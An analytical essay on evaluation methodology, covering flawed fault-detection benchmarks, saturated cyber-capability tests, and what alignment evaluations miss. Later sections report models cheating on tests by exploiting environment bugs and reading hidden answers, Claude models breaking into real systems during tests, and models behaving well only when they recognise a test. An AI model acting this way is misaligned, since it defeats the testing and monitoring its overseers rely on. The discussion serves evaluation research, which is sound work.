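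Sun and colleagues report rates of 4.75 to 5.00 percent for normal operation, close to their 5 percent target. This match may prove little, because they may have measured the rates on the same validation data they used to set their thresholds.

In kernel methods, the control limit also depends on settings chosen earlier for the kernel, a function that measures how similar two samples are. One such setting is the distance over which similarity fades. Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2026) write in *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control via kernel parameter uncertainty propagation* that most studies pick these settings by rule of thumb or by optimization and then treat them as exact. They warn that this can make control limits overconfident and alarms unstable.

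Researchers sometimes tune on the test data. In *Enhanced Fault Detection and Cause Identification Using Integrated Attention Mechanism*, Labbaf Khaniki, Golkarieh and colleagues (2024) trained a network for 200 passes through the data and kept the version from pass 87 because it had the lowest error on the test set. It scored 97.19 percent, about half a point more than the 96.72 percent scored by the version with the lowest training error. They justify the choice as picking the model that generalizes best to unseen data, but the test data were no longer unseen once they had been used to choose the model.

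Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021), in *Explainability*, may have had a larger problem of this kind. Their method removes input variables that contribute little and then retrains the network. They choose these variables using the training data in one description, but using the test data in their step-by-step list, which also includes redesigning the network if its test result is unsatisfactory. Their reported test score rose from 91.55 to 96.43 percent over 11 versions. If they followed the list, some of that rise came from fitting the network to the test data.

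The score also changes when a paper counts detected runs instead of detected samples. A program that flags one sample in 20 at random has a detection rate of 5 percent per sample. If a single alarm counts as detecting a run, the same program detects almost every faulty run, because each one contains 800 faulty samples. It also raises a false alarm in almost every normal run. If the rule requires three alarms in a row, the program detects only about 9 percent of faulty runs. A paper that reports a detection rate per run should therefore also report the false-alarm rate per run under the same rule.

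### Baselines copied from other papers

Many papers don't run the older methods they compare themselves with. *A Generalized Probabilistic Monitoring Model with Both Random and Sequential Data* (2022), for example, uses 33 of the plant's variables and takes its scores for PCA and dynamic PCA from two earlier papers. Reusing scores saves work and avoids the risk of running an older method badly, but the comparison is fair only if the earlier papers used the same variables and false-alarm rate.

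*Three-layer deep learning network random trees for fault detection* (Lu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compares a new classifier with six published methods. The classifier averages 98.56 percent over 17 faults, against 91.72 percent for a method called TceOne. But the classifier learned from labelled examples of every fault, while TceOne learns only from normal data. Most of the gap comes from Faults 5 and 16, where TceOne scores 41.5 and 52.5 percent. Without those two faults, the gap shrinks from 6.8 points to 0.7. The scoring, however, favours TceOne, which only has to raise an alarm, while the classifier has to name the right fault.

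Lu and colleagues also give their own average as 98.46 percent. Both figures could be right, because the lower one covers 18 operating states, including normal operation. They would both be correct if the score on normal operation were about 96.7 percent.

Copying an average is riskier than copying a score for a single fault, because an average doesn't show which faults it covers. In the comparison by Agarwal, Tamer and Budman, five of the 11 printed averages don't match the columns above them. The column for a one-class support vector machine, which also learns only from normal data, averages 73.4 percent, but the printed average is 62.78. The column would average that over 20 faults if it included Faults 3, 9 and 15, which the comparison leaves out, and the method had flagged about 3 percent of samples in each. The printed average therefore probably came from the original paper, which covered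 more faults. For a convolutional network, the column averages 79.9 percent, but the printed average is 85.47.

The column for the paper's own method averages 95.6 percent, but the paper reports 96.43. The gap may come from a difference in measure, since the paper labels the 96.43 both "classification accuracy" and "FDR" (fault detection rate). Including the normal samples, of which the method misclassified 1.46 percent, would raise the average to about 96.2.

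### Tracing the entries in one comparison table

Labbaf-Khaniki, Manthouri and Ajami compare their Twin Transformer network with nine other methods on all 20 faults. They label every number an F1 score, and their method has the highest average, 94. Three of the other columns match numbers that appear elsewhere.

| Entry | Label in the comparison | Where matching numbers appear | What they are there |
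|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | F1 | Agarwal, Tamer and Budman | Detection rates, 17 faults |
| Transformer | F1 | Lu and colleagues | Detection rates, 17 faults |
| Deep LSTM-SAE | F1 | Agarwal, Mireles Gonzalez and colleagues | Scores on a plant with added test signals |
| Twin Transformer | F1 | Labbaf-Khaniki and colleagues, in their own results | F1, one row higher |

For both the convolutional network and the transformer, the two papers' scores agree to within a point on all 17 faults they share. A detection rate and an F1 score would match this closely only if precision happened to be about equal to the detection rate on every fault, so at least one of the two labels for each network is almost certainly wrong. The papers also credit the convolutional network to different publications, one from 2017 and one from 2019.

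The third entry is the hierarchical network that scored 81.6, 99.4 and 100 percent on Faults 3, 9 and 15 when its designers disturbed the plant with test signals. The comparison lists 82, 99 and 100 without mentioning the signals, and the other methods may not have had that help.

The last row is a copying error. The Twin Transformer's F1 for normal operation, 72, is in the row for Fault 1, its score for Fault 1 is in the row for Fault 2, and so on down the column. Of the 20 entries, 18 fit this pattern. The column therefore shows 100 for Fault 3 and 98 for Fault 9, where the network scored 92 and 78. Labbaf-Khaniki and colleagues conclude that their method beats all the others on Faults 3, 9 and 15. With the rows corrected, it is best on none of them, and even its uncorrected scores are lower than Deep LSTM-SAE's on Faults 9 and 15.

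The method would still lead overall without the slip, because its correct average over the 20 faults is about 96. The errors in the other averages distort the comparison more. A nonlinear support vector machine has a printed average of 19, but the scores in its column average 92.6. Four more of the older methods have printed averages between 2 and 16 points too low. The table also gives one network a score of 1 on Fault 6, the loss of a feed, which simple detectors catch almost completely. The 1 probably means 1.00, or 100 percent.

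So the four columns mix at least two measures, two versions of the plant and two numberings of the faults. The resulting ranking is close to meaningless, although each number may have been correct where it first appeared.

### Descriptions that don't match the data

Papers also often make mistakes in describing the benchmark, though not every discrepancy is a mistake. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) lists 20 faults where others list 21, and both counts are legitimate because the Illinois group added the last fault.

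| Source | Statement | What the benchmark's files show |
|---|---|---|
| *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis* | Reactor kinetics vary at random | Fault 13 is a slow drift |
| Labbaf Khaniki, Golkarieh and colleagues | The data set dates from the 1980s | Presented in 1990, published in 1993 |
| Labbaf Khaniki, Golkarieh and colleagues | Fault 2 is a sticking condenser valve, Fault 3 a failed sensor | A change in feed composition, a change in feed temperature |
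| Agarwal, Tamer and Budman | 52 variables, made up of 22, 12 and 19 | Those add up to 53 |
| Labbaf-Khaniki and colleagues | 21 faults | The Rieth data, their apparent source, have 20 |
| Chen and Jiang | 960 samples in training and test runs | 480 in the Illinois training files |

Lu and colleagues exclude Faults 3, 9 and 15 because the mean and variance "show significant variations". The usual reason for excluding them is the opposite, that the changes are too small to see.

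Agarwal, Tamer and Budman give a third size for the normal training file, 500 samples, along with 480 for each fault. The size matters little for the basic PCA detector, whose T² limit barely changes between 480 and 960 samples, but it matters much more for a model with hundreds of inputs.

Most of these errors probably didn't affect the scores, since a program processes the same data whatever its user believes about it. Wrong fault descriptions are more serious when a paper tries to explain faults. Labbaf Khaniki, Golkarieh and colleagues use their network's internal weights to identify the causes of faults. Someone who believes that Fault 2 is a sticking condenser valve can't judge whether the network found the right cause.

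The benchmark also had errors from the start. The simulator's code, which the Large Scale Systems Research Laboratory distributes with its data, includes a note dated April 4, 1991 about an error in the documentation of the manipulated variables. The first three are now listed as the feeds of D, E and A, in that order, and marked "Corrected Order". Anyone working from the uncorrected list could blame the wrong feed for a fault. Another note corrects the paper's statement that disturbances 14 to 20 must be used with another disturbance. Each works alone, and nearly everyone has used them that way since.

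Under the laboratory's instructions, users have to change the random seed by hand in the source code before each simulation. If they forget, every run will have the same measurement noise, and a detector tested on those runs would look more consistent than it is.

### The same complaints about other anomaly benchmarks

Similar problems exist beyond chemical plants. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined popular collections from Yahoo, Numenta, NASA and others. They found that most of the individual series had at least one of four flaws: trivially easy anomalies, too many anomalies, wrong labels, or anomalies clustered near the end. They concluded that much of the field's apparent progress might be an illusion.

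The Tennessee Eastman test runs have two of these flaws, too many anomalies and anomalies near the end. A program that flagged everything after hour 8, without reading any instruments, would score 100 percent on every detection measure.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) criticized a scoring rule called point adjustment, which counts a whole anomalous stretch as detected if the detector flags any sample in it. The paper showed that random scores could match or beat published methods under this rule. The Tennessee Eastman plant would be an extreme case, because each run has one stretch of 800 faulty samples. A program that flags one sample in 20 at random would get a detection rate of 100 percent and, with 8 false alarms, an F1 of 99.5 percent.

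Some of this has since improved. Wu and Keogh released a new collection, the UCR Time Series Anomaly Archive, to replace the flawed ones. Hartung's group has published data from real pilot plants and uses scores that compare stretches of time without the extra credit that point adjustment gives for a single lucky alarm. But *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) still describes a severe lack of reliable and challenging test data, and notes that the UCR archive covers only series with a single variable. The archive therefore can't test whether a detector notices when two variables stop moving together, which the Q statistic was designed to catch.

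## What is lost when a dangerous-capability evaluation saturates?

When detectors all score close to 100 percent on the simulated plant, researchers can no longer tell which is better. But an AI developer who tests a model's hacking skills usually wants to know whether that one model is above a threshold, a level of ability that calls for extra safeguards. A perfect score can still answer that question even if the test can't rank models, because the developer can no longer rule out the capability and should add the safeguards.

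### Which way a capability test errs

If a test is too easy, a model without the dangerous ability can pass it, and the developer pays for unnecessary safeguards. If the test is too hard, or the testers give the model too little time or poor instructions, a model with the ability can fail, and the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. The second error is much worse, and it is hard to notice because the result looks the same as when a model lacks the ability.

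Suppose a model would succeed at a simulated attack in 5 percent of attempts, and the testers make 12 attempts. The chance that all 12 fail is

0.95¹² = 0.54

so the testers would more often than not see no successes at all. An attacker who made 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ is 99.4 percent. In general, if all n attempts fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95 percent confidence. For 12 attempts, that is 22 percent.

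Passing is usually stronger evidence of ability than failing is of inability. A model can fail for many reasons unrelated to ability, but it is very unlikely to take over a network by luck. The main exceptions are cheating and leakage, where the answers were in the model's training data.

Saturation becomes dangerous when a developer has more than one threshold. A test that every new model passes may be hard enough to show that a model has crossed the lower threshold but far too easy to show whether it has crossed the higher one. A developer who treats a perfect score as the limit of the model's ability would underestimate the model, which is a worse error than overestimating it.

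### How OpenAI came to rate its models Critical

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two relevant levels, High and Critical. Under it, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

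OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models High. In August 2026, while GPT-6 Astra was still in development, it announced that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical. By the time GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, OpenAI was saying its models met the Critical threshold.

A saturated test is enough to support the claim that we cannot rule out that a model meets the threshold, but this may mean only that the tests are too easy. Showing that the model does meet the threshold requires a test at least as hard as the threshold itself.

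According to *GPT-6 Astra*, noze's commentary on the model's release, the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. It scored 42.4 percent on ExploitGym, a harder test. The recent flaws may be more difficult, or the model may have read about the older ones in training, in which case part of the 100 percent was memory. These explanations have different consequences for safety, and we can't separate them using the scores alone. Under either one, 39 percent is not reassuring, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works.

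An outside testing company found the same pattern. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the scores on single-skill challenges are:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

Two of these suites have no room left to measure improvement in a successor. The evasion suite, which tests the ability to avoid detection, has plenty of room, and the newer model barely improved on it. Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This appears to conflict with a Critical rating, but that depends on what "hardened" means, and the best evidence on that comes from a British government laboratory.

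### The UK's cyber ranges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several companies, first probed their hacking skills through chat. It then used capture-the-flag challenges, small puzzles in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), the puzzles were unrealistic and too simple, and they barely represented the monitoring that real defenders do, so AISI built cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own.

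The first range that a model completed was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish it, in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

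Mythos Preview could not finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which centers on industrial control systems. AISI warned against reading much into this because the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network sections, so the test didn't show what it could do in the industrial part. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who had used the April failure to rule out this capability would have been wrong within weeks, without a new model coming out.

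| Range | Model | Complete solves |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
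| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough measure of progress. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would still have come out at least three solves ahead by chance about 18 percent of the time. The improvement is convincing because of the result on Cooling Tower.

In April AISI also predicted that ranges without defences would soon stop distinguishing the strongest models from each other. This happened quickly. The Decoder, reporting on later AISI tests, writes that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about seven months behind on the same range, so it still measured them well even though it could no longer separate the newest models.

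### Zero Energy and its conditions

AISI built Zero Energy to last longer. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with many standard defensive practices in place. Designers planted weak routes in the earlier ranges for models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as an enterprise network with no such route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the design and construction took five months, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a review by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber agency.

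In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved the range in every completed run. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to remain unsolved for a lot longer.

The conditions affect what the result means, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of them:

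- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- It is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users.
- The models had no internet access and no login credentials.
- A setup error gave them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

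Most of these conditions make a pass more likely. Because of the setup error in particular, the 23 successes are not evidence that the models could break in from outside. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires an attack from start to finish, and here the models in effect started with the first step already done. AISI still says the results support the Critical rating for both models, which seems reasonable for what happens after entry but weaker for the entry itself.

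The error matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones, because AISI describes its earlier ranges as also starting after the attacker has gained access to the network. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the head start alone was not enough, because Sol never succeeded. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting, a caveat that usually applies when a model fails.

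AISI and Irregular seem to disagree about GPT-6 Astra. It compromised Zero Energy, a network that AISI calls hardened, but Irregular found that it had no success against targets that Irregular calls fully hardened. They probably mean different things by the word. Nobody measures hardness on a common scale, and AISI says it can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier ranges. The obvious difference between the two findings is detection. Nobody was watching for intruders on Zero Energy, and evasion is the one skill in Irregular's comparison on which GPT-6 Astra had barely improved. So whether the model "meets" the threshold depends partly on whether a hardened target must have active defenders, which OpenAI's definition doesn't specify.

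Both Astra models succeeded in every run, but with only 11 runs of one and 12 of the other, their true success rates could be as low as 76 and 78 percent. The models do differ in time and cost. A successful run took GPT-6 Astra a median of 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168. These figures are also more useful for judging the danger, because more people can afford an attack that costs about 60 percent less.

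### How METR measures time horizons

A different approach is to use a scale with no maximum. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

METR starts with a suite of software tasks and finds out, by timing experts or by estimating, how long a human needs for each. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall as the human time t rises:

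odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When the task length t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, a 50 percent chance of success. If β is 1, a task half as long as the horizon has odds of 2 to 1, and a task four times as long as the horizon has odds of 1 to 4. The horizon at 80 percent reliability, which AISI uses for its own cyber tasks, is the task length at which the odds are 4 to 1. If β is 1, that length is a quarter of h.

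According to METR (2026), a horizon of 12 hours means that a model can replace 12 hours of human labor with a 50 percent success rate, not that it can work alone for 12 hours. METR adds that models usually finish much faster than people do.

The scale has no maximum, but the set of tasks does. Imagine a suite whose hardest tasks are six that each take an expert 8 hours, and a model that always solves the shorter ones. With β set to 1, the best estimate of the horizon depends on how many of the six the model solves:

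| Solved, out of six 8-hour tasks | Best estimate of the horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 | 8 hours |
| 4 | 16 hours |
| 5 | 40 hours |
| 6 | No upper limit |

One more solved task raises the estimated horizon from 16 hours to 40, and another removes the upper limit. A model with a 40-hour horizon would solve all six tasks about a third of the time, and one with a 1,600-hour horizon would do so 97 percent of the time. Six successes are therefore consistent with either horizon, and even more likely with a longer one. Testers need tasks that a model fails to set an upper limit on its ability, as Understanding AI pointed out about METR's figures.

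The example is close to AISI's actual situation. Its suite of short cyber tasks has only six that take an expert 8 hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process.

That limit, 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) per task, is deliberate. Without it, AISI says, success rates are so high that time horizons become "impossible to calculate". AISI allows 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, 40 times as many, and expects that models would do better still with more. The limit keeps a saturated test usable, and applying it to every model makes the trend comparable over time. Because the resulting horizons understate what the models can do, they are good for estimating how fast ability is growing but would be a poor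 basis for ruling out dangerous capabilities.

### How uncertain the recent horizons are

METR has the same problem with a larger suite. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR counted about 230 tasks, ranging in length from 1 second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. The choice of tasks alone often makes an estimate uncertain by a factor of 2 in either direction.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
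|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals overlap from about 5 to 20 hours. The upper end is 4.2 times the estimate for Opus 4.5 and 5.5 times the estimate for Opus 4.6. The lower ends are closer to the estimates, as expected when a suite has plenty of tasks that are too easy for a model and few that are too hard. Since no task takes longer than 30 hours, the 66-hour upper end for Opus 4.6 comes from extending the fitted curve beyond any task METR gave the model.

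Ajeya Cotra of METR gives another reason for doubt in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She explains that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements, and she calls the suite nearly saturated. She had guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, she thought Opus 4.6 had made her forecasts much too conservative, and the direction of the error was clear even though the uncertainty was large.

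In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the models hardly rises with human time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend line that counts every doubling as equal progress overstates the early gains relative to the later ones.

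Cheating adds uncertainty that confidence intervals don't cover. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or looked up hidden answers instead of solving the task. METR detected this more often than in any public model it had run with the same software, and the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. In the example with six tasks, suppose a model solves five honestly and cheats on the last. If the testers count the cheating as a failure, the horizon is 40 hours. If they count it as a success, the horizon has no upper limit. Neither choice is obviously right, because breaking into the test environment is itself a skill that matters for safety.

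By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR had by then published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Such a study concerns an effect in a real workplace, so it can't run out of tasks in the same way, but outsiders can't repeat it as they could a benchmark.

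### A warning that worked, or a broken instrument?

There is a good case that saturation did what it was supposed to do. AISI's small range was solved in April, and the institute immediately said it needed harder ones. Zero Energy was solved in the autumn. On the day AISI published the result, the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a title that offers no false reassurance. The response told organizations to reassess their risk and expose less of their systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

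OpenAI also tightened its safeguards. It told journalists that it had launched GPT-6.2 Astra with stricter limits on risky cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who wanted broader access. Little of the credit belongs to Zero Energy, because AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on the range from November 10 to 13, days before the launch, and OpenAI had been unable to rule out Critical since August.

The warning was also abrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in every run that finished. A pass-or-fail score that goes from zero to 100 percent between consecutive models gives no notice that the threshold is near. The Last Ones gave earlier warning because AISI counted completed steps and could see an average of 16 out of 32 before any model finished.

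Evaluators are likely to have short notice because new ranges take months to build. In February, AISI estimated that its cyber time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, and the next two models beat that trend. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of about 2.1 during the five months it takes to build a range like Zero Energy. A range only twice as hard as today's models can manage would be saturated by the day it opened. To stay useful for a year after opening, it would have to be about 12 times as hard, and the designers would have to judge that difficulty without any model able to attempt it. AISI doesn't present the doubling time as a forecast, but even a much slower rate would leave little margin.

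What a saturated test takes away is mostly information that developers need after the threshold. Once a model is too dangerous to release unprotected, the question becomes how strong its protections have to be. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into helping, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement. But if each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would get through at least once with probability

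1 − 0.915¹⁰ = 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI monitors what the model does and is stricter with users it has flagged as high risk. But whether a leak of this size is tolerable depends on how much harm the model could do for the person who gets through, and a perfect score on the capability test sets only a lower limit on that harm. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the same reason.

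The loss is greatest for later models. For a single release, a saturated test errs on the safe side, provided the developer acts on the result. But Critical is the top tier of OpenAI's framework, so a model ten times as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would get the same label and the same scores on the tests behind it.

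## What can an alignment evaluation fail to detect?

A model that passes every hacking test has shown that it can hack, so its developer knows to add safeguards. The developer learns much less from a perfect score on an alignment evaluation. A model that deceives nobody in 1,000 test runs may be honest, or it may deceive people too rarely to be caught in 1,000 runs, only in situations the test leaves out, or only when it believes nobody is testing it. The score is the same in every case, just as a T² chart looks much the same for a healthy plant as for one with Fault 3.

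### What 1,000 clean runs rule out

The formula for hacking tests in which every attempt failed also applies when every run is clean. If 1,000 independent runs show no misbehavior, the true rate could still, at 95 percent confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.0030

or about 0.3 percent. A good shortcut for this 95 percent limit is 3 divided by the number of runs.

| Runs with no bad outcome | Upper limit on the rate | Cases this allows in a million uses |
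|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These limits are worst cases, and the true rate may be zero. But a behavior can be far rarer than the limit and still matter. If a model did something harmful once in 10,000 uses, a million uses would bring about 100 cases, and a 1,000-run test would miss the behavior with probability

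0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.905

The runs in an alignment evaluation often aren't independent, because testers repeat the same scenarios. If 1,000 runs consist of 50 scenarios with 20 attempts each, the 0.3 percent limit applies only to those 50 scenarios. The limit on the share of all such scenarios that would make the model misbehave is 5.8 percent, because only 50 were sampled. Niggemann's 249 diagnoses had the same weakness, since they came from 83 runs of the plant.

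The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use. A clean record on coding tasks sets no limit on how the model behaves when it handles someone's email.

More testing helps less with rare misbehavior than it did with Fault 3. The CUSUM chart needed 127 hours to detect that fault, a little over three times the length of a standard run. To lower their limit on the rate of misbehavior from 0.3 percent to one in a million, testers need 3,000 times as many runs. Fault 3 also shifts every sample slightly, so a chart can add up the shifts, whereas a model that misbehaves once in 10,000 runs usually produces no evidence to add up.

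Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small set of prompts to forecast rare failures across a much larger one. A model's answers are partly random, so each prompt has its own probability of producing a bad one. Testers can often estimate that probability even when it is too small for the bad answer to turn up in a few attempts, for example from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word fragment. Jones and colleagues found that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of prompts, so testers can measure the trend on a small set and extend it. The forecasts worked for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as the small set contained.

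Results from 1,000 prompts could support a forecast for a million, but only if the later prompts are the same sort as the tested ones. If none of the tested prompts come near a behavior's trigger, the results contain no trend from which to forecast that behavior.

### Bad outcomes that testers miss

So far the limit assumes that testers notice every bad outcome. If they notice only a share s, the limit becomes roughly 3/(n × s), where n is the number of runs. If testers notice half of the bad outcomes and see none in 1,000 runs, they can conclude only that the true rate of bad outcomes is below about 0.6 percent.

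Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a 2026 search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did in a run, and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

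Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious.

The second search is much better evidence than the first, and the four known incidents provide a small check on it. A search that finds all four could still have a true success rate as low as 47 percent, since 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Someone had also already found these four, so they may be easier to find than any that remain.

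### How well models recognize a test

A tester can fix a small sample or a careless search with more work. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is harder to fix, because a model that recognizes a test can behave well during it and stop when it ends.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from ordinary use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five fixed questions about it, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. The transcript's score is the share of answers that classified it as an evaluation.

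The ROC-AUC below is the chance that a test transcript gets a higher score than one from ordinary use, so 0.5 again means guessing.

| Developer | ROC-AUC, oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |
| Four open-weight models | 0.78 to 0.81 |

In all three companies' model families, the newest model was best at recognizing tests. Every model in the table is older than Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current models can probably recognize tests more reliably than the ones in the table.

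Needham and colleagues made an earlier measurement in 2025, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The nine models they tested scored up to 0.83 overall, and up to 0.95 on transcripts in which a model worked through a task with tools. The change from 0.83 to the later group's 0.89 doesn't measure a year's progress, because that group replaced most of the transcripts and changed how it chose the questions.

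The results depend heavily on the protocol. Needham's group picked questions that worked well on one OpenAI model and used them on all nine models. Li and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions can understate a model's awareness by up to 0.08, more than the 0.05 gap between OpenAI's oldest and newest models in the table. All the models also tended to classify conversations written by Claude as real use more often than those written by GPT or Gemini models, so a different mix of ordinary transcripts can change which model ranks higher.

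There is also evidence from inside the models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six open-weight models studied, which have between 7 and 49 billion parameters. The ROC-AUC was above 0.7, but that figure is for the layer where the probe worked best, so it is slightly optimistic.

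Testers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw such remarks from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in up to a third of runs in 2025. Anthropic reported that their rate rose from 20 to 80 percent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are lower limits on awareness, since a model can recognize a test without writing that down. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention being tested less than 1 percent of the time.

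### What awareness does to a low score

Testers most need to know how often a model behaves better because it has recognized a test, and none of these measurements shows that. Li and colleagues asked the models directly, and they list as an open problem what models do with the recognition when nobody asks. They treat their figures as an upper limit on awareness because they reason that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot it unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly.

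The evidence that awareness of being tested affects behavior comes from experiments on models' internals. When several groups strengthened or removed the internal signal for "this is a test", the models' safety-relevant behavior changed.

Take the worst case, in which a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. Let q be the share of test runs that it mistakes for real use. Only those runs are informative, so the upper limit on its rate of misbehavior in real use becomes roughly

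3 / (n × q × s)

If the model recognizes 80 percent of 1,000 clean runs, q is 0.2, and the limit rises from 0.3 to 1.5 percent even if testers notice every bad outcome. If they miss half of the bad outcomes, the limit is 3 percent, or up to 30,000 bad outcomes in a million uses. When q is zero, there is no limit, whether testers do ten runs or a billion.

A moderate ROC-AUC for telling tests from real conversations offers little reassurance, because it averages over all pairs of transcripts. A model could avoid detection without classifying every transcript correctly, by misbehaving only in situations that no test resembles and treating every doubtful case as a test. A model with a score of 0.76 might still identify one real conversation in 20 with certainty.

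A model that thinks it is being tested can also look worse than it is, if it misbehaves because it believes its actions have no consequences. The four break-ins were a dangerous version of this, because testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic still concluded that the behavior was misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

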